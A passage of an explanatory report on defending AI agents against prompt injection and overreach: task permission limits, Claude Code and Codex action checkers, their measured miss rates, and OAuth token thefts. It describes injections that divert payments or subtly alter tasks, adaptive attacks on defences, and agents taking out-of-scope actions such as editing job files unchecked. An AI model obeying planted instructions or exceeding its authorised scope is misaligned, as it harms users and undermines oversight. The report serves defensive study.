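*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes another defence, CaMeL, in which a trusted model writes a plan from the user's request alone. An interpreter then carries out the plan and records where each value came from, so a policy can block a payment if the agent got the payee's details from an email. Planted text can't add a step to the plan, but the agent also can't add one when a legitimate email calls for it.

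The table also includes Tool Filter, which gives the agent a fixed set of tools chosen based on the request, and DRIFT, which makes a plan and checks any departure from it. "Tasks" is the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Defence | DTap attack success | DTap tasks | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 62.5% | 86.0% |
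| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 34.5% |
| Progent | 31.1% | 77.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 80.9% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 42.5% |
| DRIFT | 29.2% | 67.5% | 5.4% | 36.7% | 9.2% | 73.1% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 83.6% |

On AgentDyn, the agent completed 41 of the 60 tasks with no defence, 38 with RATION, four with Progent and none with CaMeL. The difference between 41 and 38 could easily be chance. CaMeL's attack success rate of 0.2% is not very reassuring, because an agent that can't do its work gives an attacker few opportunities.

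Under attack, agents completed more of their tasks with RATION than with no defence (69.1% versus 65.7% on DTap, and 76.9% versus 58.2% on AgentDojo). This is probably because an agent that can't carry out the planted instruction often returns to the user's task. On DTap's telecoms tasks, RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent, while Progent used 2.6 times as many.

Du and colleagues designed RATION and ran the comparison themselves, which is a reason to treat the ranking with caution. They cite an earlier version of Progent, and the newer one might complete more tasks if the user were willing to approve extra permissions. Their DTap figures for CaMeL come from another team's version, which only approximates how the original tracks data. RATION's past sessions came from other tasks in the same benchmark, a closer match than many firms would have. When Du and colleagues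 replaced them with sessions based on invented requests, task completion on AgentDyn fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, although attack success hardly changed.

There is better evidence that the strict defences make agents much less able to complete their tasks. Li and colleagues, who did not work on RATION, also found this when they tested agents using Progent or CaMeL on AgentDyn. They attributed Progent's losses to the difficulty of choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools, and CaMeL's to its dependence on the initial plan.

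Results also depend on the model tested. Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for AgentDyn and AgentDojo because attacks on the newer GPT-5.4 succeeded only 0.0% and 0.2% of the time without any defence, which left almost no room for a defence to improve security. But in DTap's travel tasks, attacks on undefended GPT-5.4 succeeded 53.3% of the time. Its near-perfect scores on the two older sets of attacks are therefore not evidence that it can do without permission limits.

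### Which limits stopped the attacks

Du and colleagues also switched on RATION's limits in stages, using DTap's telecoms tasks and AgentDyn.

| Limits in force | Attack success, DTap telecoms | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Permitted values and maximum per action | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus running totals from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
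| Plus permitted tools from past sessions | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus usual totals from past sessions | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits taken from the request produced about 77% of the total reduction in telecoms and 85% on AgentDyn. A firm with no records of past sessions could therefore get most of the benefit from the first day. The 95th-percentile thresholds added much less. They stopped no further attacks in telecoms. On AgentDyn, they cut attack success by 4.5 percentage points but also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by 6.3 points.

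With RATION, attack success on DTap averaged 16.5%, but it ranged from 4.0% in customer service and 10.3% in finance to 35.3% in coding and 39.4% in medicine. Du and colleagues note that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives RATION less to check, which may partly explain the high rate in coding. RATION also doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so it can't stop an attack that only falsifies an answer.

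Because these attacks were not designed to get past RATION, Du and colleagues ran further tests in telecoms with attackers who knew how it worked and could refine each attack over up to 200 attempts. Attack success rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and to 15.7% with another, compared with 64.5% and 42.2%, respectively, against an undefended agent.

Every successful attack on RATION depended on changing a part of the agent's set-up that RATION assumes is trustworthy. Once Du and colleagues protected that part, both attack methods succeeded only 1.2% of the time, even after the attackers adapted again. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one of DTap's 14 kinds of work. It also doesn't show whether RATION resists determined attackers better than its rivals do, because the rivals faced only attacks designed to beat RATION.

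Limits can also contain an agent that nobody has attacked. In another test, Du and colleagues sent an agent to web pages that no longer existed. With no defence, it behaved unsafely in 10 of 12 sessions, mostly by probing addresses the user hadn't asked for. With RATION, it did so in none. A detector trained to recognise planted instructions would not have helped, because the test contained none.

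### Harm done with permissions the task needs

Alhindi tested how many attacks remain when an agent has only the tools its task requires. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Mathematical proofs show that, in certain configurations, a program on seL4 can reach only what its permissions cover. The proofs don't cover the configuration Alhindi's prototype used, but the kernel enforced permissions in the same way, refusing any call to a function the agent didn't have permission to use.

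The test used AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 249 attack cases, each run three times. Attacks succeeded in 46–49% of cases, depending on the run, when the agent had access to every function, and in 6–7% when it had access only to the functions needed for the task. The hijacked agent tried 2,095 times to call functions it didn't have permission to use, and the kernel refused every call.

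The 52 attacks that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task needed. In about half of them, the agent sent money to the attacker with the same function it needed to pay a bill. Its permissions allowed payments but didn't restrict who received them.

Such permissions probably allow more than 6–7% of attacks. GPT-4o-mini doesn't always carry out a planted instruction fully, so Alhindi replaced it with a script that made every call an attack required. The script succeeded in 67 of the 249 cases, or 27%. Alhindi also took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's solution, which is the best possible case. An administrator who didn't know the task in advance would probably allow more functions. Normal task completion fell from 68% to 58% even with these ideal permissions, although with only 37 tasks the drop may be due to chance.

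Dividing the work among several agents doesn't necessarily help. Alhindi built an accounts team of five agents, each with few permissions. Only one could read suppliers' email, and it could do nothing else. The test email contained a real invoice and a note asking to change the supplier's bank account. The agents passed the note along, and in 7 of 40 runs the coordinating agent changed the account in the bank's list of payees. No money went to the wrong account in those runs, because the team had already approved the invoices using the old details, but the next payment would have gone there.

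Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with ordinary code that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 further runs, the note never reached an agent. The building firm could do the same with invoices, which contain a few predictable fields, but not with a customer's complaint that the assistant has to read and answer.

Attacks that resemble the user's task are also harder for models to resist. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote injections that ask for a slightly wrong version of what the user wanted. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a recurring payment to an account, for the same amount as the usual Spotify payment. A standard injection tells the agent to change the user's password, while Gong and colleagues' versions tell it to schedule the payment a day late, or for 51 instead of 50.

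They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and counted how often at least one of three injections worked. On AgentDojo, the standard injections worked in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases, depending on the model, while those that introduced an error into the task worked in 7.5% to 32.4%. On AgentDyn, the standard injections worked in 0% to 6.3% of cases and the error-introducing ones in 16.5% to 43.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because the standard injections had to change the simulated world, whereas most of the others only had to produce the wrong tool call.

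Gong and colleagues ran the models without any defence, so these figures don't measure how often permissions fail. But the altered payment uses the same tool and recipient as the correct one, so a permission that restricts only the tool and recipient would allow it. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't prevent attacks of this kind, because the attacks stay within the permissions the task requires.

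A limit on the amount would stop the payment of 51, but the user never stated an amount and the agent had to look it up. RATION would not set such a limit, because it takes values only from the request. The building firm's owner leaves out even more, since "Pay the roofer's invoice that came this morning" contains neither an amount nor an account number.

A policy based on that sentence can limit the assistant to one payment to the roofer. To stop a diverted payment, the code also has to take the account number from somewhere the email can't change, such as the firm's supplier records. An inflated bill would still be paid unless the firm compared it with the original order, as the invoice agent in Alhindi's accounts team does.

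## Can a model approve or block each action an agent takes?

Task permissions work only if someone can specify in advance what the task requires. A second model could instead judge each action just before the agent carries it out. Companies that offer such checkers report that the checkers catch most clearly dangerous actions and rarely interrupt harmless work. In independent tests, the checkers did much worse when the user's request left the limits of the task unclear.

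The best-documented checker is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. People who approve requests all day stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a model approves or blocks actions instead. Recent versions start terminal sessions in this mode unless the settings specify another, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

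### From tool call to decision

1. Fixed rules sort each tool call. Claude Code can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because version control lets the user review those changes. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.
2. The classifier makes a fast first check. It answers yes or no without reasoning, and its prompt tells it to block if in doubt.
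3. If the first check flags the call, the same model makes a slower second check. It gets the same input but reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If either check allows the call, the program runs it. A separate probe then scans the tool output for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place.
5. If the second check blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

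The checker, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a full language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March) with a long prompt that includes more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting data irreversibly or disabling logs. Users can override most of these rules by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's current documentation, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. A specific request does not override the built-in rule against leaking data.

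The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool outputs. This prevents the agent's messages from influencing the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps text planted in tool outputs from reaching it. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

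The disadvantage is that the classifier can't tell where a value came from. It couldn't check a payment's account number against the roofer's invoice, and neither could the version of AlignmentCheck that Abbasi and colleagues tested.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to stop agents that go beyond what the user authorised while working on the user's task, for instance by using a credential they happened to find. Its classifier can also block a hijacked agent's actions, because it evaluates the action and not the reason for it.

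Anthropic measured errors on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees' agents, 52 real overreaching actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first check would wrongly stop about 850 of 10,000 harmless calls, and the second would release all but about 40 of them. But the second check also releases some dangerous calls, which raises the miss rate for overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%.

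The sample has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which isn't permission to overwrite the project's history.

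### How often auto mode interrupts a session

A false-positive rate of 0.4% per call can still affect many sessions. If each harmless call has the same chance of being blocked, whatever happened to the calls before it, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of *n* calls is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

That comes to about 8% for 20 calls, 18% for 50 and 55% for 200. False alarms probably aren't independent, though, because one misunderstanding can cause several blocks. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks some context. If false alarms cluster this way, they affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but those sessions have more of them.

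Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block. The formula gives 10% for sessions of about 26 calls, which is a plausible length. This doesn't confirm the 0.4% rate, because Gusto's figure includes correct blocks and Anthropic doesn't give the number of calls per session. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. To support that claim, Anthropic would need to show how many of the blocks were correct.

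As with behaviour detectors, most blocks could be false alarms if dangerous calls are rare. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct. These false alarms are less disruptive than those of a detector that stops the whole session, because the agent can usually try another approach.

The rate may also be much higher for other kinds of work. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, which resemble the building firm's work more than programming does. Auto mode blocked about 12% of the authorised actions it checked. Some of the difference may arise because its default settings are designed for software development and list little beyond the current project as trusted.

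### Comparison with human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

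The testers became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They also caught little that the classifier missed. They refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The experiment is good evidence that routine approval is a weak defence. But the testers had no code of their own to protect, and a developer working on a company's live database might read each request more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result may not apply to less obvious cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study.

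Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

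### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature but relies more on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing information. It therefore has more evidence about what an action will affect, but planted text can also reach the reviewer.

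*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the injection test also included deletions and data tampering, it caught 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses minor.

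They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% is only an approximate false-positive rate, because users who approve nearly everything will have approved some harmful actions. The sample also covers only requests to leave the sandbox, so the rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used one set of these attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on a second set that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

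Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined rate includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the rate on unfamiliar attacks may be higher. Anthropic doesn't report whether the improved classifier also blocks more harmless calls.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, or 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

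This perfect score is weak evidence about the classifier, because the same attacks almost never worked without it. With no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would perform against attacks designed for newer models or for auto mode itself.

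A safeguard could make more of a difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 successes) when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time (42 successes) with automatic review. Full access also turns off the sandbox, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the reviewer and how much from the sandbox. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, and the new version could produce different ones.

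Neither checker is guaranteed to stop attackers who target it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their own testers misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack that works against both products in their standard configurations.

### When the request is ambiguous

The least favourable results come from an independent test in April 2026. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Many requests were deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel stale jobs for a range of tickets when similarly numbered jobs belonged to someone else. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change.

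The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the answer key allowed.

| Actions | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Part of the 81.0% miss rate comes from edits that auto mode doesn't check. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode didn't send these edits to the classifier because the file was in the project folder. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for program code, but if a file controls a working system, undoing an edit may not undo its effects.

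Even on the actions it checked, the classifier's miss rate was 70.3%, about four times Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of tasks and don't consider the results contradictory. Anthropic's sample consists of real actions that a person noticed and objected to, while their test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The false-positive rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from ordinary coding work, whereas Ji and colleagues counted only actions that changed something, many of which were close to the limit of what the user had allowed.

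The agent also completed about as many of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode (42) as without permission checks (38), and the difference could easily be chance. A language model labeled each action as permitted or not, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would move the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### What changes when the user states the limits

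Yang and colleagues repeated these tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached a checker. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 37% of permitted ones. Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 (93%) and blocked 10% of permitted ones. Twenty-four actions are too few to establish that Claude Code improved on its 70.3% miss rate in April.

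None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. A likely reason, Yang and colleagues found, is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the checker had no access to that rule.

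A checker that lacks information can still be wrong to approve an action. Anthropic's design treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, Anthropic says auto mode should block an agent that guesses which job a user wants to cancel, because the job might belong to someone else. But a checker that blocked every guess would also stop many permitted actions, so asking the user would often be better than approving or blocking.

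Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch. They resubmitted the same recorded actions to each checker, with and without that sentence.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
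| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's classifier doesn't always make the same decision, so its figure for the original requests is 67% here and 54% above. In three rounds with the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. The improvement with stated limits is much larger than this variation, but it is a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key and a real user might leave something out.

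Stating the limits helped the agents too. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

A more powerful checker model did not have the same effect. With the original requests, a stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual one missed 77. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to make any of the 197 second checks, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On the AgentDojo tasks, this raised the number of authorised actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

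Some errors remained even with clear limits. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it correctly rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible.

Hiding tool outputs from the checker also caused errors. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common checking procedure. When told the limits but not shown the outputs, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations. Showing them the outputs reduced this to 4%. None of these outputs contained planted instructions aimed at the checker, so the test did not measure the risk of showing them.

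## How can a stolen token be detected or made useless?

A checker can block only the actions that an agent proposes, so it can't stop a thief who uses a copy of the agent's token. In August 2025, a thief used tokens stolen from a widely used chat agent to copy companies' customer records for at least ten days before anyone cancelled the tokens. Some newer tokens work only with a matching secret key, so many thieves can't use them. These tokens don't help against a hijacked agent, because its program holds both the token and the key.

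### How an agent gets and uses a token

The owner of the building firm connects the assistant to the mailbox once. With OAuth, this usually works as follows:

1. The program that runs the assistant sends the owner to the mail provider's sign-in page, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The owner signs in there, perhaps with a password and a code from a phone, and approves the list. The assistant never receives the password.
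3. The provider gives the program two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox and often expires after about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the program uses it only to get new access tokens.
4. The program attaches the access token to every call. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its permissions cover the request.
5. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the provider and gets a new access token. The owner doesn't have to do anything.

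The owner proves their identity only in step 2, so a thief who copies the token after that needs neither the password nor the phone. In step 4, the service checks the token but not who is presenting it. The ordinary bearer token in Hagverdiyev's study contained a signature, the intended service, the account, the task and an expiry time. A copy contains the same information, so it passes the same checks.

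The thief's requests appear in the mail service's logs, not in the assistant's trace. The provider's logs record any use of the refresh token.

### The Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to their other software, including Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Its owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker later reached Drift's servers in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens from there.

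According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including user details, sales records and support cases. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and other credentials. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

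Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The internet company Cloudflare, a confirmed victim, reports that the attacker took the text of its support cases. Customers sometimes paste passwords into such messages, so an attacker can use one stolen token to obtain other credentials.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. That was twelve days after the first known use of the stolen tokens and two days after the last, so the attacker may already have finished. Salesloft told customers that day that it had detected a security issue and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. It didn't tell them that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google published its warning on 26 August and two days later advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially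 compromised. Salesforce removed Drift from its app store and later disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce and Slack.

The logs contained a strong clue to the theft, although neither Google nor Salesloft explains what revealed it. Of the 20 network addresses that Larsen and colleagues link to the attacker, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Clari/Salesloft told Drift's partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, and advised them to investigate any successful connection from elsewhere. A company that had applied this rule on 8 August could have caught the attacker's first request. The attacker deleted records of the queries in Salesforce, but this didn't affect the logs.

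### Two thefts in 2026

A similar theft in June 2026 ended much sooner. Klue sells software that gives sales teams information about their competitors and connects to their Salesforce accounts. On 11 June, an attacker added code to the part of Klue's system that manages these connections and collected access and refresh tokens. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that Salesforce alerted Klue to suspicious activity on 12 June, and that Klue replaced its OAuth credentials the same morning.

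Other accounts differ on who noticed first. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, credits Klue with the discovery in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026). So does Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), which also reports that Klue didn't cancel all its customers' credentials until 13 June. Klue's own account is probably more reliable about the discovery, since it credits another company. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) confirms that the company's security teams detected unusual activity, but doesn't describe what was unusual about it.

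The attacker could still take a lot of data in a day. McCabe and Feminella (2026), in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, found that the attacker's scripts ran for about 24 hours without setting off the usual alarms, and sent nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes to at least one victim. They say the alarms didn't go off because companies monitor connected software much less closely than employees' accounts. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that the theft had affected them, according to FINRA, and several of them were security companies.

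The other case involved an AI tool from Context.ai. Trend Micro traces the attack to a malware infection at the company in about February 2026. The attacker obtained OAuth tokens and used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company, which disclosed the breach in April. Context.ai says it learned about the stolen tokens partly from information Vercel provided, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026).

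Context.ai and Klue both learned of the theft with help from a company where the attacker had used the tokens, since the logs there would show their use.

### Signals of a stolen token

Microsoft (2026) found that the attackers' activity in these Salesforce campaigns often looked the same as legitimate use and produced none of the usual sign-in anomalies. Detection therefore has to rely on how the token is used after the service accepts it, although the main signals all have innocent explanations too.

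| Signal | What happened in the thefts | How a legitimate agent could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| New network address | The Drift attacker connected mainly through Tor | Its hosting company moves it to another server |
| Unusual volume | The Klue attacker sent nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes | The owner asks it to find every invoice from the past year |
| Unfamiliar resource | The Klue attacker queried many types of customer record | The owner gives it a new kind of task |
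| Failed requests | The Klue attacker asked for tables that were too large or off limits | It guesses the wrong name for a folder and tries again |

Most of these signals are harder to interpret for agents. An employee downloading 10,000 customer records at three in the morning is worth investigating, but an agent may do this every night as part of its job. An agent's work can also change as soon as somebody types a new request. The service receiving the calls usually doesn't have access to that request, so it can't determine whether there is a good reason for an unusual call.

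The network address is an exception. Employees travel and work from home, but a company can run an agent on servers with fixed addresses. The service can then reject requests from any other address, without a score or threshold. McCabe and Feminella recommend this for connected software. The rule would have blocked the attacker's Tor connections in the Drift case, but it can't stop an attacker who sends requests from the agent's own servers. The attackers in the Drift and Klue cases might have been able to do that, because they had broken into those companies' systems.

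Query volume is a less dependable signal because a patient thief can keep it low. McCabe and Feminella think the Klue attacker deliberately kept the first queries slow and steady to blend in with normal traffic, then gave up stealth for speed in the later burst. An alarm set to catch only the burst would have missed the earlier queries.

Since the thefts, Microsoft has added alerts for software that connects to Salesforce from a new address, requests a new type of record, or uses a new part of Salesforce's interface. The alerts rely on Salesforce's event-monitoring service, and a customer without it would have fewer log records to examine. Even the detailed logs differ in what they include. Datadog notes that one of them gives the caller's address but not the software the caller used. Microsoft doesn't report how many thefts the alerts catch or how many false alarms they raise.

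### Microsoft's detections for agent identities

Microsoft also monitors agents through Entra, its service for managing identities and issuing tokens. Microsoft says the software builds a behavioural baseline for each agent. Its documentation lists six detections:

- The agent tries to reach a resource it doesn't usually use.
- It signs in much more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach a resource it has no permission to use, which could mean that somebody is testing a stolen token.
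- It signs in on behalf of a user whose account already looks compromised.
- Its activity matches an attack pattern that Microsoft knows about.
- An administrator confirms that somebody has compromised the agent.

The last item records a conclusion someone has already reached, so it can't reveal a theft by itself. None of the six specifically compares an agent's network address with its past ones, although Microsoft's known attack patterns might include suspicious addresses.

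All six detections run offline, meaning they assess activity after it happens. An administrator can set a policy that blocks agents rated as high risk, but a thief who acts quickly may already have the data by then. The detections may also miss a thief who copies an access token and presents it to the service that normally accepts it, because the thief doesn't need to sign in and Entra's sign-in records may show nothing unusual.

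The documentation gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. A separate Microsoft guide says that blocking risky agents does not affect legitimate ones, but gives no supporting figures. That claim is unlikely to hold for every alarm, because the risk report lets administrators mark false positives.

### A test on login records

The closest published error rates come from a test of ordinary computer logins. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) set up a Linux computer, attacked it from another, and condensed hundreds of log entries into 75 short scenarios. They labelled 51 as anomalous and 24 as normal, then compared three language models with two standard security tools, Wazuh and OpenSearch. Wazuh uses fixed rules, and OpenSearch looks for statistical changes.

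| Detector | Anomalous scenarios caught | Normal scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 of 51 (88.2%) | 2 of 24 (8.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 of 51 (68.6%) | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 of 51 (31.4%) | 0 of 24 |
| Wazuh | 16 of 51 (31.4%) | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |
| OpenSearch | 13 of 51 (25.5%) | 0 of 24 |

GPT-OSS answered in the required format for only 22 of the 75 scenarios and classified 21 of those correctly. The anomalous scenarios among the other 53 count as misses, so its low score mostly reflects formatting problems.

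The comparison gives the language models an advantage. Each model received a list of seven warning signs and a written summary of the relevant events, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. Wazuh and OpenSearch had to work from the logs. Grouping scattered log entries into a meaningful episode is a large part of detecting an attack, and the researchers had already done this for the models.

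The test included only 24 normal scenarios, so Llama's actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 27%. If 2% of scenarios were attacks, only about 18% of its alarms would be real, even at the measured rate of 8.3%.

The study didn't test agents or stolen OAuth tokens, and its warning signs suit people better than software. They include activity with no overnight break, very regular timing, repeated sequences of actions and extreme speed, all of which the building firm's assistant could show on an ordinary day. The severity scale also counts behaviour that strongly suggests automation as an anomaly, so a model using it might flag the assistant just for being an agent. A thief with a valid token doesn't need to guess passwords, so there would be no failed logins to detect. Llama's 88.2% is therefore weak evidence that a language model could detect the theft of an agent's token.

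### Expiry and revocation

Providers can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly. A thief who copies only a one-hour access token, at a random moment during that hour, has an average of 30 minutes to use it.

A one-hour limit would not have prevented a serious loss in the Klue attack. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog, so the attacker's 1,000 queries could in principle have returned up to two million records in 15 minutes, though many queries probably returned far fewer.

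Short lifetimes also do little against a thief who has the refresh token, because the thief can use it to keep getting new access tokens. The Klue attacker stole both kinds, and Datadog found that they used refresh tokens to keep access to some victims' data. Some providers replace the refresh token every time a program uses it. If the thief and the agent then both try to use the same one, the provider can tell that two copies exist and cancel them.

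Revocation means cancelling a token before it expires. Cancelling the refresh token prevents the thief from getting new access tokens, but an existing access token may keep working because many services check only its signature, permissions and expiry time, without checking with the provider whether it has been revoked.

Continuous access evaluation lets a service reject an access token before it expires. The provider notifies the service during a session when something important changes, such as when an administrator disables an account or cancels its tokens. Both the provider and the service must support this feature.

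For a thief who can renew access tokens, the time available is:

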